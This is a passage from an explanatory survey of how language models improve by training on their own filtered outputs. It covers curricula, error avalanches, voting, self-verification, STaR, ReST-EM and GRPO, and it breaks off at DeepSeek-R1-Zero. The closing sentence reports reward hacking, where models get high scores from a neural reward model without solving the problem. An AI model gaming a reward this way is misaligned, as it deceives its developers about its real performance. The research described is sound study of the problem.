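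Lee and colleagues also ran reverse addition on two pretrained Llama models from Meta, with one and three billion parameters. Both got further beyond their training lengths than the small model and could take larger steps, and the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. Pretraining seems to help, but the comparison with the small model doesn't isolate its effect. The Llama models kept their positional encodings, were far larger, and had probably seen plenty of arithmetic before the experiment.

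### What the loop cannot supply

In this loop, the model writes only the answers, while people supply the problems and decide which ones are harder. Both are easy to do for sums, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody has a precise scale of difficulty for mathematics in general or for tasks in ordinary language. Some imprecision may be tolerable, since the range of safe next steps in difficulty widens as training goes on.

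The loop also needs a model that already gets some of the next problems right. When the training data contain only the final products, without written steps, the model generalises poorly to longer numbers, and Lee and colleagues consider self-improvement infeasible in that case. With written steps, multiplying longer numbers mostly requires more of the same operations, so the model has some ability to build on.

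This condition can fail even for addition. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) repeated the one-digit schedule, with a length filter, on a different set-up. The model could add nine-digit numbers after the first round but got no further in 16 rounds. The same study tested a method that assembled long answers from shorter sums the model could already solve. This method reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. The results are averages over only two starting models, but they show that the loop's success with addition depends on how the base model generalises.

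### A proof that the length can double

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that a loop of this kind works for one family of problems, those that require state tracking (following something through a series of changes).

Suppose three cups are in positions 0, 1 and 2, with a ball under the cup in position 0. The first move swaps positions 0 and 1, so the ball goes to 1. The second shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front, so the ball goes to 2. The third swaps positions 1 and 2, so the ball ends in position 1. Each move is a permutation, a rearrangement of the positions.

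In the format that Huang and colleagues use, every state has a randomly chosen name. The problem would look roughly like this:

q = swap01(p), r = shift(q), s = swap12(r), p = 0

The model has to write q = 1, r = 2, s = 1. This is a problem of length three, and the written states are the model's chain of thought.

To write r = 2, the model needs two earlier clauses, r = shift(q) for the move and q = 1 for the current position. Attention can find both by matching the name q. It gives each earlier clause a weight, with all weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted mixture. The feed-forward layer, another part of the network, then applies the move in the same way however many moves the problem has.

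Attention, however, gets harder as problems get longer, because each additional clause takes a little weight away from the two that matter. Huang and colleagues call a model's attention *concentrated* if almost all of the weight is on those two clauses. How concentrated it becomes in training determines how much longer the problems can get before the model fails.

#### Why permutations are harder than rotations

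If the only moves are rotations, which shift all positions by the same amount, attention becomes very concentrated, so a model trained on problems of one and two moves can solve far longer ones directly. With arbitrary permutations, the proof guarantees only that the model can solve problems longer by a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to distractors, which are clauses whose move is wrong but happens to give the right next position. With five positions, 24 of the 120 permutations move the ball from one given position to another. If the model attends to a distractor by mistake, its answer is still correct, so training does little to focus its attention on the right clause.

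Distractors can hardly be the whole explanation, because a random rotation of six positions also gives the right result one time in six. In the proof, another difficulty arises because many permutations have the same effect on a given position, so the feed-forward layer learns to respond unequally to the move and the current position. This makes it harder for training to balance attention between the two relevant clauses.

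#### The theorem

The training scheme first uses correct answers to teach the model single moves and then sequences of two. From then on, the model labels its own data. At stage k, the previous model writes out the states for problems of length 2ᵏ, and the new model trains on them. The theorem states that the resulting model solves problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹ with an accuracy of

1 − 1/poly(d),

where d is the number of different tokens and poly(d) is a polynomial in d, so the error vanishes as d grows.

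Each doubling of the problem length adds irrelevant clauses and can at most roughly double the weight that such clauses receive. If that weight was below 1%, it is still below about 2% at the new length, and the model still gets the answers right. Training on those answers then brings the weight back down before the next doubling. The number of available names limits the problem length and grows in proportion to d, so about log d stages are enough to reach the longest possible problem. Going from length 2 to 1,024 takes nine doublings, while adding one move per round would take 1,022 rounds.

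For five or more positions, transformers of fixed depth probably can't solve this problem at arbitrary length without written steps. The loop therefore extends a real step-by-step calculation, though each step is as easy in a long problem as in a short one.

#### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers a one-layer transformer without positional encoding, and every clause has the same five-token format. Training updates only the two parts of the attention weights that can match names, and it uses exact averages over all possible problems instead of a finite sample. The guarantee holds as d tends to infinity while the number of positions grows extremely slowly.

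Training on the model's own traces is also relatively simple. In the self-training stages, the feed-forward layer stays fixed, and attention learns only from the second state in each long problem. Most importantly, the previous model's answers are almost always right at the doubled length, so errors don't build up.

In experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a less restricted one-layer transformer with two attention heads on five-move problems with correct answers, then on its own answers to problems of 10, 20 and 40 moves. For permutations of five positions, the final model was almost perfect on problems of up to 160 moves, even though it had to write every state itself and an early mistake could make the later states wrong. A model for rotations of six positions reached the same length after training only on five-move problems.

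The researchers also shuffled the clauses that describe the moves, and the trained models still found the right ones, which confirms that they were searching by name. The researchers suggest that positional encodings would tie a model to the positions it saw in training. Lee and colleagues' small model also had no positional encodings, which may help explain how far it got.

### When a gradual schedule pays off

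Small steps are safer than one large jump, but they don't prevent errors from growing. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses a classifier whose data change gradually. It has correct labels only at the start, and after each change it labels the new data itself and retrains. If its initial error is α₀, its error after T changes is at most

e^(cT) · α₀

for some constant c. Jumping straight to the final data can leave it with 0% accuracy after only two changes. But the exponential growth can really occur, even with unlimited unlabelled data. This favours schedules with few rounds, provided each step stays within the model's range.

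If a verifier removes the wrong answers, harder problems mainly reduce the amount of training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study this case. If a model answers a share x of n questions correctly, it has about nx accepted answers to train on. Leaving out a small correction, they show that its accuracy after the round is, with high probability, at least

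1 − γ − K/√(nx).

Here γ is the share of questions that may be much harder for the model than average, and K depends mainly on how many different models training could produce. A better model produces more accepted answers, which improve the next model.

Suppose γ is 0.05, K is 10 and each round has 1,000 questions. If the model starts at 20%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 24%, 31% and 38%, then levels off at about 50%. If it starts at 15%, the guarantee falls in every round. With 2,000 questions per round, the guarantee rises from any start above about 7% and levels off near 68%. Real accuracy can be higher, since the formula gives only a lower bound.

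Their experiments also found that problems were most useful when they were neither nearly impossible for the model nor nearly solved. After three rounds on school word problems, Llama 3.2 1B fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%, while Qwen3 32B rose from 38.6% to 43.8%. On easier mathematics problems, the same Llama model rose from 18.9% to 36.1%, while Qwen3 32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

A curriculum can keep problems in this middle range as the model improves. Liu and colleagues compared a curriculum with one difficulty level per round to a fixed mixture of all difficulties in every round, using the same number of questions for both. In theory, the curriculum helps most when neighbouring levels differ moderately. When the levels are nearly the same, their order makes little difference, and when they are too far apart, the model gets too few correct answers at the next level. In tests on finding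 the shortest path in a network, the curriculum generally started to beat the mixture at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

Liu and colleagues also tested schedules between strict staging and the fixed mixture, where each round emphasised one level but still included the others. An intermediate schedule was best for nine of the ten types of mathematics problem they report, which exclude types where the order hardly mattered or the levels were too similar. Strict staging did worse than the fixed mixture on four of the ten, though on two of these the difference was about the size of the measurement error. On one type, finding the nearest whole-number root, strict staging scored 6.6 percentage points lower than the mixture.

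Without an outside check, a curriculum can also reduce mistakes in the model's judgements, because easier problems are easier to judge. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is who, and the puzzles get harder with more people. Google's Gemma 3 4B judged its own solutions several times, and training favoured those it mostly accepted over those it mostly rejected:

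| Training puzzles | Accuracy on all puzzles | Accuracy with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| 2–5 people mixed, one round | 41.1% | 16.7% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| 2–3 people only, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 with correct answers used for checking | 53.3% | 29.8% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the curriculum beats the mixture, but the curriculum had two rounds and the mixture only one. Three rounds on the easiest puzzles alone also did almost as well, so the order of the puzzles may explain little of the gain. Checking the second round against correct answers made a much larger difference, especially on puzzles with more people than any in training.

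## Removing wrong answers before training

Even with a careful curriculum, a model gets some of the new problems wrong. Training on those answers can cause an error avalanche, in which the model makes more mistakes every round. Zhang and Parkes blamed this for the end of SECToR's training. If the share of wrong answers doubled every round, 0.1% would grow to 1.6% after four rounds and 51% after nine.

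Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern. In reverse addition, each new model's answers to problems one digit longer were usually less accurate than the answers it had trained on. Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition and the mazes fell within a few rounds. A model first trained on correct products of up to 5-by-5 digits solved only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit multiplication problems after seven rounds.

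### How many errors a loop can tolerate

To find out what sets off an avalanche, Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the training data. They first looked at the model's own mistakes in reverse addition, which were mostly missing digits near the end of the answer or digits that were off by one. They then added errors at round 5 or round 20 and ran the loop for five more rounds. Some errors were random numbers of the right length. Others imitated the model's own mistakes by changing the last three digits by one, dropping up to three of them, or both.

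The loop tolerated errors up to a certain share, but above that share, accuracy on longer numbers fell sharply. Imitated mistakes did more harm than random numbers. The model also tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5.

In another test, the researchers replaced answers in the 19-digit training set with random numbers and left the older data as it was. Even with 80% of the 19-digit answers replaced, the model learned to add numbers of that length. A model trained on its own 19-digit answers did worse than one trained on randomised answers of about the same accuracy.

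This is probably because random errors contradict each other, so correct addition is the only consistent pattern in the data. A model's own errors share a pattern, such as a missing last digit, which the next model can also learn. A filter that lets through a few similar errors may therefore do worse than one that lets through many unrelated ones.

Models also memorise their individual mistakes. Lee and colleagues collected the wrong answers from the 19-digit training data and tested later models on the same problems. Accuracy on these problems fell as training went on, because the wrong answers stayed in the data. The models could still learn to add longer numbers, apparently by treating the errors as exceptions.

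Generating more data does not reduce the harm from wrong answers. Ten base models each produced between 10,000 and a million 11-digit sums for their own training. If a model got fewer than 98% of these sums right, a larger set made its successor worse, even though the successor saw the same number of 11-digit examples in total. Perhaps a model can memorise a few wrong answers that it sees repeatedly, but learns a rule from many different examples of the same mistake.

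### Answer length

The simplest filter works because wrong answers to unusually long problems tend to be too short. In multiplication, the short outputs often lacked one or more written steps. Problems of the same size have correct answers of nearly the same length, so Lee and colleagues deleted any output that was too short compared with the longest one in its batch. They allowed a difference of 2 tokens for ordinary addition and 10 for multiplication.

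For ordinary addition, this was enough to keep the loop going for 60 rounds. But the filter can't remove an answer of the right length with a wrong digit, and it only makes sense where harder problems need longer answers. A short computer program, for example, can be better than a longer one.

### Agreement between models

Models trained on the same task from different random starting points often disagree about problems just beyond their training data. Lee and colleagues used this disagreement to filter out wrong answers. They trained five models in parallel and kept an output only if at least four produced it. After the initial training, the models correctly multiplied 5-digit by 6-digit numbers 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the outputs that passed the vote were correct. In the self-training loop, the models reach problems of this size only after several rounds of easier ones.

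A short calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose each of five models is right on 31% of problems, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are right is

5 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69 + 0.31⁵ ≈ 0.035.

So a correct answer passes on about 3.5% of problems, or roughly 1,700 out of 50,000. A wrong answer passes only if four models make exactly the same mistake, and how often that happens depends on how popular the mistake is:

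| Chance that a model gives the most common wrong answer | Problems on which that answer passes | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 20 million | practically 100% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 0.67% | 84% |
| 31% | 3.5% | 50% |

If the models rarely give the same wrong answer, nearly all the surviving data are correct, even though each model is wrong more than two thirds of the time. In this simplified calculation, the measured 93.3% would correspond to each model giving the same particular wrong answer about 15% of the time.

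Real models are not independent. If they all find the same problems easy, more correct answers pass the filter. For example, if all five solved the same 31% of problems, the filter would keep every one of those answers. Shared mistakes are harmful, though, because the filter can't distinguish a wrong answer that four models agree on from a right one. These are also mistakes that the models already tend to make, which is the kind that did the most harm in the injection tests.

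In multiplication, most wrong answers were too short, even in the runs with voting. The models seem to share the mistake of skipping a step, and a length filter can remove the resulting short answers. Voting alone worked better than the length filter alone. Using both gave nearly perfect 6-by-6 multiplication by round 7 and 9-by-9 by round 31.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the five models had to be separate. When all five trained on the same self-generated data, they did worse on longer numbers than when each trained on its own data. It made little difference whether they had started from the same initial data. A single model that generated five times as much data, without a vote, did worse than one that generated the normal amount. The vote therefore needs models that make different mistakes, which here meant training five models instead of one.

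For the mazes, the researchers could compare voting with an exact check, because a program can easily test whether a path follows the connections and ends at the right point. They kept a path only if three models all produced it, and this worked about as well as the exact check. In the version with growing mazes, more than 99.7% of the accepted paths were correct.

Even models from different companies share some errors. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for past closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index. Both were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

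### Agreement between versions of a question

A single model can also check itself by answering several versions of a question that should have the same answer. SECToR, for example, had the model add two numbers in both orders, a + b and b + a, because the written steps of slow addition differ between them. For each order, the model took one slow step and answered the remaining sum directly, and the two totals had to match.

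Zhang and Parkes measured how much each part of their procedure helped. When the model answered longer sums directly, its error rate was extremely high. Working through them in slow steps lowered the error rate, and the vote among five guesses lowered it further. The swapped sums then removed some of the remaining errors.

Swapping the two numbers catches mistakes that depend on their order, but not mistakes that affect both orders equally. For example, a model that drops every carry gets 73 instead of 83 for both 47 + 36 and 36 + 47. Rewriting the sum as 50 + 33, which needs no carry, would expose this error. But someone has to know which changes leave the answer the same, and that is much easier for sums than for questions in ordinary language.

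### Voting among one model's answers

Instead of training several models, developers can sample many answers from one model and take a majority vote. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the solutions that led to its most common answer. They never checked whether that answer was right. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the results were:

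| PaLM | One answer per question | Vote among many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Most of this gain is distillation, since the model learned to give at once the answer it could already reach by voting. But voting also became more accurate, so the model did more than reproduce its earlier votes. It also did better on six sets of questions it had not trained on. Training on final answers without the written reasoning helped much less, raising single-answer accuracy to only 61.6%.

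The method worked despite some wrong votes, partly because wrong answers that won usually had fewer solutions behind them than correct ones, and so added fewer examples to the training set. Huang and colleagues found that answers with more support among the 32 solutions were more often correct.

#### When the vote becomes the reward

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, repeats the vote as the model trains. The model samples several answers to a question and gets a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. It trains on these rewards, then repeats the process. Because the method doesn't need the correct answers, it can train on the test questions themselves.

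Rewarding the answer with the most votes makes that answer more frequent, whether it is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the votes in each round, while the right answer goes unrewarded and becomes rarer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has a majority.

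Agreement rises in both cases, so a rise can't show that training is going well. To look for warning signs without using correct answers, the *Extinction Window* paper tracks the share of samples that give the leading answer to each question and how often the leading answer has changed recently.

The vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that voting reduces dozens of samples to one winning answer. An answer that wins with 51% of the votes gets the same reward as one that wins with 95%, although the first is much less certain.

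Taking more samples solves only part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the vote's errors into those caused by bad luck in a small sample and those caused by bias in the model, whose most likely answer may be wrong. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The vote is then wrong 32% of the time with five samples and 13% of the time with 31. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 68% of the time with five samples and 87% of the time with 31.

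Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias is generally impossible to detect without outside information, so their method deals only with the bad luck. It makes training more cautious on questions where the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Correcting the bias takes something other than more votes, such as the external tools in *Tool Verification*, whose results can overturn a popular wrong answer.

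### The generation-verification gap

A model can also read its own answers and judge which ones are correct. This could keep a correct answer that most samples miss, if the model recognises it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues measure how useful these judgements are.

Let f(y | x) be the probability that a model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers, here the share that are correct. A verifier g, which can be the same model, scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Weighting the answers gives a new distribution

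f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(score of y),

and the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap between this and the original 40% is 24 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was.

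The gap limits what a round of training can be expected to achieve. If the new model reproduces the accepted answers with a loss in accuracy of at most ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε. Song and colleagues prefer the gap to the rise in a model's score as a measure, because the score can rise for other reasons. In one experiment, two models improved by more than their gap after the first round, because fine-tuning had also taught them to write answers in the format the test required.

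A model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, then average over all questions. In the example, the relative gap would be 24/60, or 40%.

#### Where the gap is large, small or absent

Song and colleagues had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every way of asking for the judgement, although they solved some of the problems. With the more reliable ways of asking, the relative gap seemed to grow by a constant amount each time the computation used to train the model doubled.

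The researchers also had one model judge another's answers. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, because its remaining errors were harder to find.

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for three sizes of the Qwen2 model on factual questions and on small sudoku puzzles, with four rows and four columns:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
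|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Factual questions: gap (points) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap (points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

A model can benefit from a task being easy to check only if it has learned how to check it. Checking a filled sudoku grid is much easier than filling it, but only the largest models could use this advantage. For the 72B model, the gain was almost twice the original accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

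Combining judgements can widen the gap, because a model catches different errors when asked in different ways. On mathematics problems, Qwen2 1.5B had a gap of 5.3 points when it labelled answers as correct or incorrect, and 2.8 points when it reasoned before giving a score. When an answer had to pass both checks, the gap was 7.7 points.

#### Facts

Judging answers may help even with factual questions, because a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't yet recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on reworded statements of 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. In every model family, recognition came before recall. Further training usually closed the gap between the two abilities, though one small model kept it throughout. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, the gap opened again, because they lost the ability to recall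 the original facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

Large commercial models have similar gaps for facts that appear only moderately often in their training text. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When shown scores by the researchers, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, removing the ones it rejected would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers from 50% to 87%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a model is likely to accept its own mistakes more often than wrong scores from another source.

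This also helps explain why *Mind the Gap* found almost no gap for facts. Davidson and colleagues showed the models the right answer, but a model that filters its own answers must generate the right answer before it can recognise it. Filtering may help a model recall a fact it half remembers, but not one that never appears among its samples.

Models also adapt poorly at judging answers when a fact changes. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A loop that relied on such judgements could let outdated answers back into its training data.

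### Training on answers the model has accepted

The three-stage check in *Self-Verified Distillation* makes a weak judge stricter through repetition. In the main experiments, the model Qwen3 4B wrote eight solutions per question and judged each solution five times at every stage, so a solution needed 15 favourable verdicts to pass. Suppose a right solution has a 97% chance of getting each favourable verdict and a wrong one has an 80% chance. If the verdicts were independent, 63% of the right solutions would pass but only 3.5% of the wrong ones. As with voting, repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

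On two sets of programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. With filtering, the best settings improved its scores by 4.2 and 6.7 percentage points. However, an earlier method called Simple Self-Distillation improved programming ability without any filter, so unfiltered data isn't always harmful.

Filtered data also helped in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on one competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. The average gain was 8.4 points with the three-stage filter and 4.9 points with a simpler filter that checked only whether a solution was correct. The difference may not be due only to what the filters checked, because the simpler filter used five judgements per solution and the three-stage filter used up to 15.

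A strict filter needs many candidate solutions. When the model wrote few per question, more checking could leave too little to train on. The gains also depended on model size, averaging 3.2 points in mathematics for a 0.6B model and 4.6 for an 8B model. The smaller model became slightly worse on one set of science questions.

The same checks can select an answer when the model is used, without training. This takes up to 168 model calls per problem, while the trained model uses one. The trained model still scored higher in five of six comparisons.

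#### Training the judge

Better judgement would make all of this work better, but it does not come automatically with better problem-solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They used reinforcement learning for both, and tested the models' judgement on solutions from a different model:

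| Qwen2.5 model | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve problems hardly improved the smallest model's judgement and made the 3B model's judgement worse, but it improved the 7B model's judgement almost as much as training to judge did. At all three sizes, alternating between the two kinds of training gave better results than training only to solve problems.

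The trained judges also improved majority votes. After the 1.5B model learned to judge, adding its judgements to the vote raised accuracy on three of four problem sets and left the fourth unchanged. Before that training, its judgements made almost no difference on three sets and lowered accuracy on the other from 14.3% to 10.7%.

Chen and colleagues used reference answers to decide which judgements to reward. Their method therefore needs training problems with known answers, even if the resulting judge can later assess solutions to problems without them.

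## Learning to reason from answers that can be checked

Many mathematics problems come with a final answer but no written solution. A model can write its own solutions, and a program can compare the last line of each with the known answer. If developers then train the model on the solutions that end correctly, it may learn to reason better, even though nobody has shown it how to solve those problems. Unlike a vote among samples, this check rejects a wrong answer even when most samples agree on it. But it doesn't check the reasoning that led to the answer.

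### STaR

In *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built such a loop from a set of problems with final answers and about ten worked examples. Each round went as follows:

1. The model read the worked examples, then wrote out reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. Where the model had failed, it tried again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ended in that answer, the researchers kept it too but removed the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
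4. They fine-tuned the base model on everything they had kept. The resulting model wrote the next round's solutions, but training always restarted from the base model to limit overfitting.

The base model was GPT-J, which is open and has six billion parameters. At first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with written steps. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. GPT-J reached 76.3% when trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Without hints, accuracy on sums of each length stayed low until the model had mastered sums one digit shorter.

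The researchers also tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options, and on the school word problems of GSM8K:

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so the model stops improving when it no longer solves new ones. On GSM8K without hints, the final training set covered only a quarter of the problems after 36 rounds. Hints supplied reasoning for another 1.2%. GPT-2, a smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

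### The loop as expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints and sampled many solutions per problem instead. They called their method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure for fitting models with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is the solution y to a problem x. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the solution ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. Each round t then has two steps:

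E-step: q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_θₜ(y | x)

M-step: choose θₜ₊₁ to maximise the average of log p_θ(y | x) over solutions drawn from q

In practice, the E-step is sampling and filtering, and the M-step is ordinary fine-tuning. If both steps were exact, the average log-probability of a right answer on the training problems would never fall. Real rounds use a limited number of samples, so they don't have this guarantee, and even exact steps wouldn't guarantee the same for new problems.

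Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem for training. The larger model solved 41.0% of the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the process helped slightly more than drawing more samples in one round.

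On programming problems, where test cases checked the code, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse. Its score on the training problems kept rising, though, which suggests it was overfitting to the only 2,342 problems in the set.

The model also learned more from its own correct solutions than from human ones, even when both sets had one solution per problem for the same 5,000 or so problems. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

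#### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Later rounds often bring more training data as well as a better model, which makes it hard to tell what causes a gain. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore used 2,000 solutions in every round, with no more than one per problem, and discarded the previous round's data. The model wrote ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers sampled from the correct ones. Unlike Zelikman and colleagues, they continued training the latest model. The results for Google's Gemma2-2B were:

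| Training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| Round 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Round 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Round 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| Round 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| One round without the filter | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| One round on human solutions | 45.5% | 83.0% |

Two thirds of the gain came in the first round. With 500 test problems, the small differences between the last rounds could be due to chance. The test required an exact answer format, and learning that format may explain why even unfiltered training raised single-attempt accuracy. But filtering clearly mattered, since it added seven points with the same amount of data.

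Larger models gained quickly. Gemma2-9B rose from 66.4% to 82.4% in three rounds, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round using 6,000 examples.

### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected reward. For a single problem with a reward of 0 or 1, this is the model's chance of answering correctly:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · r(y), summed over all solutions y.

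To improve it, training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · r(y) · ∇log p_θ(y).

All terms with r(y) = 0 vanish, which leaves

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · ∇log p_θ(y), summed over correct solutions only.

The factor ∇log p_θ(y) is the direction in which fine-tuning on solution y would move the model's parameters. So this policy gradient amounts to fine-tuning on correct solutions, each weighted by how often the model produces it. Sampling from the model applies this weighting automatically, because a solution with a probability of 10% makes up about 10% of the samples.

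Zelikman and colleagues derive this link and describe STaR as an approximation. STaR takes only one solution per problem, usually the model's most likely one. It also trains on the same batch for many steps, so after the first step the data come from an older version of the model. Standard reinforcement learning generates new samples much more often.

The weighting favours easy problems. If a model solves one problem in 24 of 32 attempts and another in only two, the first contributes twelve times as many examples. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem reduces this ratio to five, and keeping one solution per problem, as Costello and colleagues did, gives both problems equal weight.

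### Learning from failures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, can also use the wrong answers. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

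Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model tries 47 × 36 eight times and gets 1,692 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give:

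| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if some answers came closer than others. The same happens when all eight are right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in only 8% of groups of eight, or 15% of groups of sixteen. Like STaR, GRPO therefore can't learn from a problem until the model samples a correct answer.

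Subtracting the mean reduces the noise from the particular answers sampled. It doesn't change the average direction of training, because a constant reward has no net effect across all possible answers. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the weighting, giving a rare success on a hard problem more influence.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises the average over the group of

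min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so the objective stops rising when updates from one batch make a good answer much more likely or a bad one much less likely. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. PPO, an older algorithm, usually needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward.

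### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had received no fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests, and to whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score the answers, because models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem, a failure called reward hacking.

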